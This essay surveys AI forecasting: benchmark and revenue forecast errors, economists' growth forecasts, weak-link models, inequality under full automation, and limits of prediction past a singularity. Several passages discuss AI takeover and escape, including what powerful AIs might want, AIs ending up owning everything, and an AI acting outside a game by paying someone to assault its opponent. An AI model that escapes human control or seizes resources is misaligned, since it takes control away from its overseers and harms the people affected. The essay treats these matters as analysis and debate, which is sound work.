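None of the median forecasts for 2025 predicted that scores would stay the same. Even on Cybench, the median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, when the actual gain was 47. In the 2022 tournament, individual participants did no better over the 38 questions than an algorithm that assumed nothing would change. This result would be very odd if the participants' main fault were expecting too little change. The algorithm did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen, and partly because others were about things that change slowly.

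Continuing the wrong trend explains much more of the error. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year, and Cotra's forecast allowed only modestly for a faster recent pace. In April 2026, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, which raises growth over a year from 4.5-fold to eightfold. People who had looked at the data and understood compounding could still get a forecast badly wrong by averaging over too many years.

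The revenue forecasts reflect both this mistake and a simpler one. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion included a number for OpenAI that was several months old, and Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median respondent in effect expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold. The same growth from the correct starting point would have given nearly $22 billion, so the stale figure accounts for about 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, since many respondents extended a trend of two- or threefold growth a year and revenue grew 4.8-fold.

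Extrapolating from the most recent trend isn't always more accurate. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. On SWE-bench, many respondents expected the score to climb the steep part of an S-curve to around 90%, but progress slowed near 80%.

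Some forecasters gave little reason for expecting growth to slow. The expert panel's median forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026 implies that the 80% horizon doubles about every seven months. At that pace it would pass eight hours in autumn 2027, but the panel's median forecast for that was 2030. The experts may have foreseen an obstacle, or doubted that METR would have enough long tasks to measure such a model. Different experts may also have given the two medians. If none of these explains the gap, the panel was treating rapid growth as temporary.

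Some smaller errors seem to have come from misreading how questions would resolve. The revenue question was about the yearly rate at the end of 2025, not the total for the year, and forecasting the total by mistake would give too low a number. Of the 33 explanations respondents gave, Epoch AI found that nine clearly used the yearly rate, two clearly used the total, and 22 were too vague to tell. On RE-Bench, a few people forecast scores above the maximum of 1.82.

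Other respondents understood the question but misjudged who would report results. Many gave low figures for Cybench because they thought companies would avoid advertising a model that was good at hacking. Changes to the tests also complicate the comparison. OSWorld's maintainers altered most of its tasks in July 2025, so nobody can say exactly how much of that year's rise came from better models. The LiveCodeBench forecast was adversely affected by a rule that may have been easy to overlook, which counts the best score on any quarter's problems. With only 15 problems and many models competing, this rule favours high scores.

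### What a test score leaves out

Epoch AI compared respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later, and found no significant difference in how well they had forecast the tests most relevant to AI research. People who agree about next year's scores can still disagree by decades about when human-level machines will arrive, because they interpret the scores differently. For example, a model that beats human experts on RE-Bench may still be unable to run an AI company's research, because RE-Bench uses seven tidy problems with quick feedback, whereas the company's research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs going on at once.

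The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, thinks models become more impressive as fast as the optimists predict but "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict". The revenue figures are evidence against his second claim, since spending on AI grew much faster than even a very optimistic group expected. But revenue doesn't measure how much AI has changed customers' lives or jobs.

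Nearly all these forecasts are about what machines can do or what companies earn. People who underestimated AI scores on Cybench were wrong about machines. The original charge describes almost the opposite mistake, which is to expect machines to improve while everything else stays the same. Someone could have predicted every score in the 2025 survey exactly and still have imagined the machines of 2040 working in today's offices, schools and families.

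## Expecting powerful AI in an otherwise unchanged economy and society

An all-else-equal assumption changes one thing in an imagined future and leaves the rest of the world as it is today, as when someone imagines the machines of 2040 in today's offices. The charge that discussions of the singularity assume the future will resemble the present is strongest when it is aimed at this assumption, because it can hold even if the forecast of AI is perfect.

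Economists hold other things equal, often for good reasons. When they estimate how the price of coffee affects its sales, they can assume that incomes stay the same, because the price of coffee has very little effect on incomes. Holding other things equal is much harder to justify for an AI that could do most jobs, because it would affect incomes, prices, taxes and much else.

Forecasters who expect something to stay the same may have argued for it rather than assumed it. A fair test is whether they name something that would keep it in place even if AI were as powerful as they suppose. The claim that there will be lawyers in 2050 because there have always been lawyers fails this test. It might pass if the forecaster instead cited a law that lets only people argue in court, provided legislators would still have reasons to keep that law.

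### What economists expect if AI surpasses people

The best evidence comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey that asked people to suppose powerful AI had arrived. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average to complete.

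Participants read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people do. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter summary of the study, adds that this AI could run a business as well as a highly competent chief executive.

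According to the instructions, the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people used it. Regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing organisations might delay its use. However, an ability counted only if AI could perform the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, the moderate one 47% and the slow one 39%. The table shows each group's median forecasts for 2050. Growth is the US economy's average yearly growth over the preceding five years. Labour participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

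| | Growth, all things considered | Growth if AI progress is rapid | Participation if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

Growth of 3.5% would be impressive but familiar, since the US economy grew by about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973. The fall in labour force participation would be larger than any in recent decades. Economists expect participation to fall to 59.2% by 2050 even in the slow scenario, mainly because the population is ageing, so AI accounts for about four points of the roughly seven-point fall.

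Other answers are even closer to the present. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects 6% unemployment in 2050. Business and analytical jobs still make up about a fifth of the labour force, as they do now, and workers use generative AI during 62% of their working hours. Average life satisfaction falls from 6.7 to 6.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Economists also predicted which occupations would grow by 2030. Assuming rapid progress made no statistically detectable difference to their answers, though the samples were small.

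Some of the economists expected more change, and a median forecast can hide a serious chance of a break from past trends. Their typical 80% range in the rapid scenario was 1% to 7% for growth and 45.5% to 61% for labor force participation. At 45.5% participation, tens of millions of people would have left the workforce. But nobody's median came close to the 30% growth that some researchers consider possible.

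### Two readings of the survey

On one reading, the economists accepted that AI could become powerful but assumed that everything else would stay the same. The survey's design may have encouraged this. Karger and colleagues note that the forecasting page prominently displayed historical data, and that participants may have adjusted their forecasts too little from it. When the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered similar questions in February 2026, its members gave rapid AI progress a higher probability than the earlier participants had, but made almost the same economic forecasts.

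On the other reading, the economists had reasons to expect continuity, and many wrote them down. The most common reason was that new technology takes a long time to spread. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity measurably. Other economists cited shortages of chips and power stations, political instability, trade wars and an ageing population.

Some of these reasons apply better than others in the rapid scenario. Companies might well take more than a few months to reorganise around an AI that arrived in 2030, so a cautious forecast for that year is easy to defend, but by 2050 they would have had 20 years. An ageing population slows growth today because it reduces the supply of workers, which matters much less if robots can do nearly any job. Anyone who counted ageing as a major drag in the rapid scenario was carrying over a present-day constraint that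 the scenario largely removes. The published summaries don't show how many people did this, since people gave many of these reasons for their overall forecasts rather than for this scenario.

Electricity shortages and regulation are better reasons. A world full of robots would need more electricity, and voters might want more regulation if AI threatened their jobs.

Karger and colleagues also tried to find out whether economists disagree mainly about AI or about its effects. They split the variation in economists' forecasts of growth in 2030 into four parts:

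| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement about the economy was about 50 times as important as disagreement about AI. For labour participation in 2050 the gap was larger, at 40% for the economy against 0.2% for AI. This contradicts Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that the dispute is "about the AI, not about the economics".

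The result is less surprising given how little the economists expected AI to affect growth. Their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario are only about one percentage point higher than for the others, so an economist who gives that scenario a 20% chance instead of 7% will expect only 0.13 points more growth overall. If economists thought rapid progress would bring growth of 30%, the same difference in probability would shift their forecasts by several points.

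The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about the economy. This probably matters little, because the median growth forecasts for the two differ by only 0.6 points. A more serious problem is that the rapid scenario has no upper limit. Two economists could both accept it while one imagines AI that barely qualifies and the other something far more capable. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this, but think most participants understood the scenarios in much the same way. Participants who departed from the descriptions usually assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics, which suggests that some of them were forecasting the effects of a less capable machine than the one described.

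### How weak links restrain growth

The best argument for modest growth comes from the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, and it allows for rapid improvement in AI. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) treats production as a chain of tasks that must all be done. If machines do some tasks extremely well, output still depends on the rest, which they call weak links. The idea has become associated with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold, however well the other parts worked.

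Suppose an economy consists of ten equally important tasks, each producing one unit, and that total output is their harmonic mean. To find a harmonic mean, take one divided by each number, average the results, and divide one by that average. This gives great weight to whichever task produces least. At the start, total output is 1. Now let machines perform nine of the ten tasks without limit. One divided by an unlimited number is zero, so the average is just a tenth of one, and total output is 10, the same limit that Thorstad gave for a process in which one-tenth never speeds up. More generally, if a share s of the tasks becomes limitless, output rises to

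1 / (1 − s)

times its starting level. Unlimited production of half of everything merely doubles output. Even at 99%, output rises a hundredfold and then stops.

How tightly the last tasks hold back the others depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. With σ below one, the multiple becomes

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is now the share of total spending that goes on the automated tasks. The harmonic mean is the case where σ is one half. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, which makes the weak links more restrictive. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so making it limitless would raise output by about 2% with the harmonic mean and by less than 1% with their figure. Automating all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth.

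This calculation also assumes that all else stays equal. Jones and Tonetti derive it "assuming no other changes", so output from the remaining tasks stays the same. But in the example, machines have taken over the jobs of nine-tenths of the workers. If they all moved to the tenth task and were equally good at it, its output would rise tenfold, and total output would reach 100 instead of 10. Jones and Tonetti's fuller model does let workers concentrate on the remaining tasks, which multiplies the gain by a further 1/(1 − s).

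| Share of tasks without limit | σ = 0.5, workers stay put | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers stay put | σ = 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 × | 4 × | 1.3 × | 2.7 × |
| 90% | 10 × | 100 × | 2.7 × | 27 × |
| 99% | 100 × | 10,000 × | 7.2 × | 720 × |

Spread over 20 years, a 2.7-fold increase adds about 5% a year to growth, and a 27-fold increase about 18%. The real gains would be smaller, because limitless output is an extreme case and an accountant needs time to retrain as an electrician. But weak links alone don't imply growth as low as 3.5%. A forecaster would also have to assume that machines will take over tasks slowly or that displaced workers will be of little use elsewhere.

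Jones and Tonetti do argue for slow automation, from historical trends. In their model, automation produces ideas, and ideas make more automation possible. In one projection, machines across the economy keep improving relative to people at the rate they have in American business since 1950. Growth then rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are just 13% higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

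The model therefore does not predict that the economy will stay much as it is. Even in the first version, growth eventually explodes if machines can do every task, and falls to about 0.5% if 3% of tasks always need people. The two paths look the same for the next 75 years, so nobody could tell from decades of data which one the economy was on, as with the curves that fit past output equally well.

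The historical measurements are also less certain than the equations make them look. Nobody keeps records of which tasks machines have taken over, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each had been automated over the decades. They call this "heroic" and warn that their numbers may change. If automation actually proceeded at half the pace ChatGPT estimated, some of their main results become much weaker.

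### Whether the past rate of automation will last

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives evidence for expecting continuity. Average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, a period that included the arrival of electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. A desktop computer is now roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but growth did not speed up. Someone who had known in 1970 how cheap computing would become might reasonably have expected most workers to be obsolete by now.

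Past experience is a serious argument against the view that better computers must bring faster growth. But in each of those cases, the technology automated only some tasks and people kept doing the rest, whereas the rapid scenario involves a technology that can do most tasks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) accepts that growth could accelerate once machines take over the vast majority of weak links, but expects this to take a long time.

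Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, doubts that numbers fitted to the past would still hold with AI. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas help with all tasks at once, whereas a company that had automated everything except one expensive step would focus its research on that step. AI might also help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would change the rate at which research produces ideas. Coey suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third kind of input that grows with investment. These are good reasons to expect faster growth than the model gives, but they don't establish how much faster, and Coey admits that proposing changes to a model is much easier than building one.

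Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects more directly, arguing that the value of σ matters so much only because people perform the weak links and the supply of people grows slowly. If robots could do general work as well as people, the remaining bottlenecks would be things like energy, which an economy can produce more of. The blogger expects such robots by about 2030 and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

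Much of this disagreement is about particular jobs. Jones and Tonetti think people may still be needed for several decades to comfort confused dementia patients at night, rewire old buildings, run kindergartens, negotiate delicate deals or play professional sport. Bayesian Investor replies that by 2030 machines will be better than people at whichever of these jobs growth requires. That date looks very optimistic for rewiring old buildings. But, as the reply implies, growth depends on some of these jobs more than others. An economy that can't rewire buildings can't easily build more factories. Sport, however, may always be played by people and take up much of what they spend without limiting how many factories or power stations anyone can build.

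### Byrnes's four complaints about economics

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, thinks that economists' training leads them to misjudge future AI (*Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, 2025). He uses "artificial general intelligence" to mean a combination of chips, programs, electricity and robots that can do what ambitious adults do, such as founding companies, doing research and learning new skills. He stresses that this did not yet exist when he wrote.

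Byrnes's first complaint is about the words "labour" and "capital". Economists class a machine as capital, and capital normally makes workers more productive. An AI that could start a business and learn a trade would behave more like an additional worker, but calling it capital encourages people to think of it as a better tool. One commenter replied that economics already has a suitable concept, human capital, meaning skills that someone can acquire and use. Another thought economists leave out autonomous AI because they don't expect it, not because the word "capital" has confused them. Byrnes answered that he doesn't object to people who consider this kind of AI and judge it unlikely, only to those who have never considered it.

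The second complaint is about the equilibrium price, at which buyers want exactly as much as sellers offer. Wages need not fall when a population grows, because the newcomers find new things to do as well as competing for existing work. A product usually gets cheaper to make as a factory makes more of it. Byrnes argues that AI workers would combine these two effects. Their work would stay valuable as their number grew, while the cost of making them fell, so making more would always be profitable. He concludes that no equilibrium price exists.

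A commenter pointed out that a market can be in balance at every moment while it grows, and that economists study growing economies all the time. The commenter is right, and Byrnes's conclusion is too strong as worded. The more important question is how fast the number of AI workers could grow. The commenter expected shortages of chips and electricity to raise costs. Byrnes replied that designers would find a way around any scarce component, since the human brain runs on sugar, water and oxygen. But, as the commenter responded, redesigning the whole supply chain could take many years even if it is possible.

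Another commenter asked who would buy everything, since machines don't go to restaurants. Byrnes answered that spending on ambitious projects also creates demand. Jeff Bezos puts about $2 billion a year into his rocket company, and the economy would not collapse if more people spent their money that way. The commenter agreed, but only about people who spend their own money without expecting a profit.

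Byrnes's third point is that gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, is a poor guide to how much the world has changed. A new technology might transform life but be so cheap that it adds little to GDP, while regulation keeps other industries expensive. A commenter replied that if AI transformed many industries, GDP adjusted for prices would show it. That seems likely for a large and lasting change, though GDP could easily miss part of it. Jones gives another example of how AI could have large effects without much growth. If weak links hold back production, damage to a single link can also cause large losses, so someone who misused a powerful AI to hack the financial system could do enormous harm long before AI raised growth much. A forecast of 3.5% growth is therefore not enough to show that an economist expects an otherwise familiar world, and the answers about jobs and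 unemployment are better evidence.

Byrnes's last complaint is that economics courses teach people to look for trades that benefit both sides, when conquerors have often done better by killing people and taking their property. He thinks anyone who has read about colonialism would ask what powerful AIs wanted and who could stop them, and that economists learn not to ask because factory equipment doesn't try to take over countries. One commenter thought this was uncharitable, since most academics doubt that superintelligence will come within a decade or so, and economists are no worse than others. Byrnes replied that timing can't be the whole explanation, because people routinely worry about what the climate will do in 2050 or 2100.

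Byrnes's evidence is mostly his own conversations and a few published examples. One is the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Byrnes says that Acemoglu assumed, without discussing it, that the next ten years would bring nothing far beyond today's language models. If so, this is a clear case of assuming continuity without arguing for it. But a handful of examples can't show how common the habit is. An economics professor who commented on the post recognised the habit in colleagues, while someone else pointed to a growing number of economists who do study transformative AI.

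### The case for explosive growth

Economists have also built models in which AI transforms the whole economy. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments about whether AI could speed up world growth about tenfold, to around 30% a year. At that rate, the economy would double in under three years. According to Karger and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

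The argument is that growth today is limited because a country can't double its workers in a year the way a company can double its machines, so additional machines gradually become less useful. If machines could do the workers' jobs, investment could increase machines and labor together. Suppose a machine that replaces one worker produces half its own cost each year, after running expenses, and its owners spend half of that on more machines. The number of machines then grows by 25% a year. If the machines also do research that makes the next ones cheaper, growth speeds up further. This would restore the feedback from output to population in Roodman's model, with machines in place of children.

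Erdil and Besiroglu also count the one-off gain as machines replace people, which would be large if the replacement happened quickly. They consider nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what its owners want. They think most of these are unlikely to be decisive, but that high confidence in explosive growth is unwarranted.

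Erdil and Besiroglu's forecast and the economists' median both assume AI that can do most of what people do, but they differ by about 26 percentage points of growth. Some of the gap comes from wording, since AI that surpasses people at most tasks may still fail at the few that matter. Erdil and Besiroglu can't settle that by pointing to their feedback loop, because it requires machines to replace people almost everywhere. They argued explicitly for a break with the present, while Jones and Tonetti argued just as explicitly against a sudden one. The two pairs come close to agreeing in Jones and Tonetti's faster version.

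### Who would own everything

Economists can work through the effects of AI in great detail while assuming that the law stays the same. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) ask what would happen to inequality if machines replaced all human labour. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless governments redistribute wealth or something like a major war destroys it. Piketty's reasoning is that the rich save more of their income and earn more on their savings.

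Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers to use it. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, for example. As the rich accumulated capital, each unit of it earned less and wages rose, which limited inequality. If robots can use the capital instead, that limit disappears. All income eventually goes to the owners of capital, and those who save the most become steadily richer relative to everyone else.

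They measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. The US figure is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The highest income figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. After full automation, they think the figure might settle at about 0.95 even if everyone saved the same share of their income and earned the same return, and would rise further if saving rates or returns differed. Without strong redistribution, nearly everything would belong to the heirs of today's richest and most patient investors.

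Trammell and Patel expect more than technology to change. They think ordinary houses will lose much of their importance as wealth, and that poor countries will stop catching up with rich ones because cheap labour will no longer attract investment. But they also expect courts in that future to still recognise shares bought today.

In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, lists the unstated assumptions behind predictions of extreme inequality. They are that humans survive and remain the main owners of capital; that they can still make sensible decisions about it, though machines are far cleverer than they are; that governments can tax the owners; and that everyone respects private property without limit, even ownership of a galaxy. He accepts that extreme inequality follows from these assumptions, but sees no good reason to make them. If AIs could own property, he argues, the best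 investors would be AIs, and they would end up with nearly everything. If AIs couldn't own property, it is hard to see how they would do business.

Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, makes the same objection by saying that a person might as well write "I OWN YOU" on a card and wave it at the sea. Oliver Habryka notes that property rights have not been robust to changes of this size in the past. Russia's revolutionary government took the landowners' estates in 1917, and the revolution was a much smaller change than the arrival of superhuman machines would be.

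Some of the criticism is unfair. Mowshowitz asks why there would be heirs in a world that had presumably cured ageing, but Trammell and Patel do mention that the owners might never die. They also say that they are exploring what follows if Piketty's model holds, and one of their conditions is that AI helps make the world more stable. They recommend a worldwide progressive tax on property, so they can hardly regard it as sacred.

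So they partly acknowledged the continuity and gave one possible mechanism for it: whoever controls the first powerful AIs might use them to enforce existing claims. That could happen, but it needs an argument that the AIs would obey and that their controllers would respect other people's shares. The proposed tax would also need a government strong enough to collect from people who own almost everything.

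*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) disputes the economics instead, mainly the claims that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that a tax on capital is essentially the only remedy. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Albrecht, an economist, admits to having no good intuition about galaxies in a thousand years and therefore thinks it reasonable to build from the basics. That approach is reasonable provided that someone checks which of the basics depend on humans being in charge.

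### Whether there would still be factory farms

People who campaign against factory farming face a similar problem, because many of their projects take decades to produce results. A campaign to replace cages with barns by 2050 assumes that farms will still keep hens then. Someone who expects transformative AI before 2050 could predict more factory farms, because AI will make people richer and richer people eat more meat, or could predict that the farms will close because AI will help scientists grow cheap meat without animals.

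Each of these forecasts changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. In the first, people become much richer but farming technology hardly improves. In the second, technology improves but people readily give up meat from animals, and farmers who would lose their livelihoods fail to get the new product banned. A better forecast needs to cover the price of the alternatives, what people want to eat, and who makes the law. Factory farming might still survive in that forecast, but because of something like a lasting preference for meat from animals, rather than because the forecast left out other changes.

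The uncertainty also affects what campaigners should do now. A reform that helps animals within five years is worth having whatever happens afterwards, but the value of one that starts to help in 2050 depends on farms still existing in roughly their present form.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, openly argue for continuity with the present in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that its effects will spread over decades. They do not mean that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

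Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and adoption, which depends on how quickly people, companies and laws adapt. Factory owners got little from electricity for about 40 years, until they redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slower still where mistakes can kill people, as in medicine, because regulators and professionals will insist on going slowly. They also expect more jobs to consist of supervising AI.

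The AI Futures Project replied in July 2025 that AI was already spreading unusually fast, with doctors, lawyers and officials using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to reorganise. In the group's *AI 2027* scenario, AI first transforms AI research inside the companies that make it, which doesn't require hospitals or courts to change. If that research produces AI far more capable than any person, the slow spread of earlier, weaker systems may be a poor guide to what comes next.

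Both sides can point to recent evidence. AI companies' revenue and Anthropic's research have sped up, while driverless cars have spread slowly and the Clay Mathematics Institute has kept to its usual pace.

Narayanan and Kapoor clearly pass the first part of the test because they name what would keep change slow, but the second part is harder. Regulators can delay an AI that needs their permission, and companies need time to reorganise around a tool their employees have to learn. An AI that could found its own company, as in Byrnes's definition, would not have to wait for existing companies to reorganise, though it would still need customers, electricity and permission to operate. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will escape human control in this way, so their forecast of slow change depends partly on a forecast about AI itself.

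Later in 2025, members of the two camps published a joint statement of what they agreed on. They expect AI to behave as a normal technology until someone builds a system that can do nearly everything people can. They also agreed that such a system would not be a normal technology if it arrived and came into use within the next few years.

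## Whether anything can be predicted beyond a singularity

If AI that can do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology, forecasters have to describe what would follow it or admit that they can't. Someone who pictures today's offices and governments surviving may argue in defence that nobody can know what would replace them, so the present is all anyone has to work from.

As it stands, the claim that nothing can be predicted beyond a singularity does not justify assuming a familiar future. If nobody can know anything about life after a singularity, a future with offices is no more credible than one without, and a forecaster should spread probability over many futures instead of settling on the familiar one. If the present does offer some guidance, the future is partly knowable, and the forecaster should explain which features of the present provide that guidance. The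 loss of guidance may also be a matter of degree. *Induction Ain't What It Used to Be* (Ćirković and Walker, 2021) argues that predicting the future from the past will work less well over time, which is a much milder claim than that it will stop working.

### Vinge's wall

Vinge first ran into the problem as a writer. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in the online AI safety reference Arbital, quotes his account of proposing a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell's rejection began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

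Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, turned this into a historical argument. Animals mostly adapt to new problems no faster than natural selection allows. People can try out possibilities in their heads, often thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations much faster still would be as different from us as we are from the lower animals, and it could create still more intelligent minds in even less time. Vinge wrote that at that point "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

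Vinge was thinking of minds that differ from ours in kind as well as speed. He calls a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman", and doubts that a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of dog experience, would ever reach a human insight. "Strongly superhuman" minds might copy and merge parts of themselves, or grow and shrink to suit a problem. Most theories of human behaviour rest on the assumption that each person has one mind, which nobody can duplicate, so they might be useless for understanding such beings.

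This is a good reason to discard models that depend on how people think, but not the laws of thermodynamics. Vinge himself expected the new minds to communicate over very fast networks, and he thought there would still be work for machines of roughly human ability, some of them more like whales than people. In the earlier passage he wrote that extrapolation breaks down and "new models must be applied", so he didn't rule out models altogether.

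### Popper's argument and MacIntyre's wheel

The philosopher Karl Popper had a more general argument, which needs no superhuman minds. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he attacked theories, such as Marx's, that claim to find laws of history and use them to foretell its next stages. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the five steps:

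1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no theory of history can predict as theoretical physics does.
5. Historicism aims at such a theory, so it collapses.

The first premise is hard to dispute. McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he could not know what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births. The premise applies even better to a singularity than to the past, since a burst of new knowledge is supposed to drive all the other changes.

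Popper supports the second premise by saying that if knowledge really grows, we can't know today what we will only know tomorrow. That is true almost by definition, but it only rules out knowing the content of a discovery in advance. People can still predict that someone will make one. In 1908, for example, the engineer Alan Campbell Swinton described a television system with a cathode-ray tube at each end. He could foresee its purpose and much of its design, but not which material would work in the camera, and he admitted that perhaps no known material could.

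Experts could likewise estimate the probability that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems without knowing a proof, but predicting the proof itself would have required solving the problem.

The third step goes too far if it covers every kind of prediction. According to the passages in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post on the book, Popper thought his argument ruled out predicting events only to the extent that new knowledge might influence them, and that economists could still predict what will happen under stated conditions. He also believed he could prove that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. If he was right, a superintelligence couldn't know its own discoveries in advance either.

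The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *After Virtue* that nobody could have predicted the invention of the wheel, as The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* recounts. A forecaster would have had to explain what a wheel was, and doing that would have meant inventing it.

The wheel is an unusually good example for MacIntyre because inventing it consists mostly of having the idea. Physicists, by contrast, have been able to describe a fusion power station for decades but not to build a profitable one. Even in the case of the wheel, someone who had never imagined one could have predicted that people would find easier ways to move heavy loads, since they badly wanted to.

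But predictions of that sort may not be very useful. Rutherford was right when he hinted privately that atomic research might matter to Britain's defence, but nobody could have planned for nuclear weapons from that hint. The consequences depended on what physicists found, and the same will be true of many discoveries after a singularity.

MacIntyre gives three more sources of unpredictability: people can't foresee their own undecided choices, they try to outguess one another, and small accidents can have large effects. None of these depends on human biology, so rival superintelligences might be just as hard to predict. He still thought people could make modest predictions, and that nobody could plan a life without them. Charles Taylor, replying to an earlier version of the argument in *A Response to MacIntyre* (1972), argued instead that prediction is difficult because human events partly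 consist of how the people involved understand them. On that view, marriage may no longer have a clear meaning after a singularity, so it may not make sense to forecast how many people will be married.

Social scientists do predict some things. In *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, Lohse (2024) rejects three arguments that social events are unpredictable in principle, and points out that nobody expects social science to predict exactly what a group will do on a given day. Social science aims for rough predictions that hold with a certain probability. One of Lohse's examples is a model in which two types of people each mildly prefer not to have too many neighbours of the other type. In a computer simulation, they separate into uniform districts, though nobody wanted that. The modeller can forecast this because they know what each person prefers, but nobody knows what strongly superhuman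 minds would prefer.

### Losing to a better chess player

A beginner playing a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's next move but can be nearly certain of losing. Arbital makes a similar point about Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict all its moves could play equally well by making them. Its programmers couldn't predict them all, but they knew that it would try to win.

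An observer can be very confident about who will win a chess game while knowing almost nothing about the moves that will lead there. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and an observer with no idea which it will choose gives each a 5% chance. Now imagine a program called RandomBlue that picks among the moves at random with those probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose, so her forecast of the result doesn't come from her forecast of the moves. A move she thought unlikely probably has a merit she missed if Deep Blue makes it, but is probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

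The comparison holds only if the difference in ability is large. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by 3.5 points to 2.5, according to *Chess and Informatics*, a set of lecture slides. Kasparov won the first game. On the usual rating scale, a gap of only about 60 points would produce that match score on average. A player 400 points weaker than the opponent can expect about one point in 11 games, and a player 1,200 points weaker about one in a thousand games.

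It also depends on knowing what the opponent wants. Arbital's partial answer is that very different goals call for some of the same means. People who found an alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that the cables carried power, even without knowing what the power was for. This supports a forecast that superhuman minds would collect energy, but not the more important forecast of what they would do with it.

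The other problem is that an agent loose in the world can act in ways that a board game doesn't allow. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a beginner knows a chess program won't reach out and upset the pieces. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the game, unless it can also act outside the game, for example by getting onto the internet and paying a bystander $20,000 to punch that person in the face.

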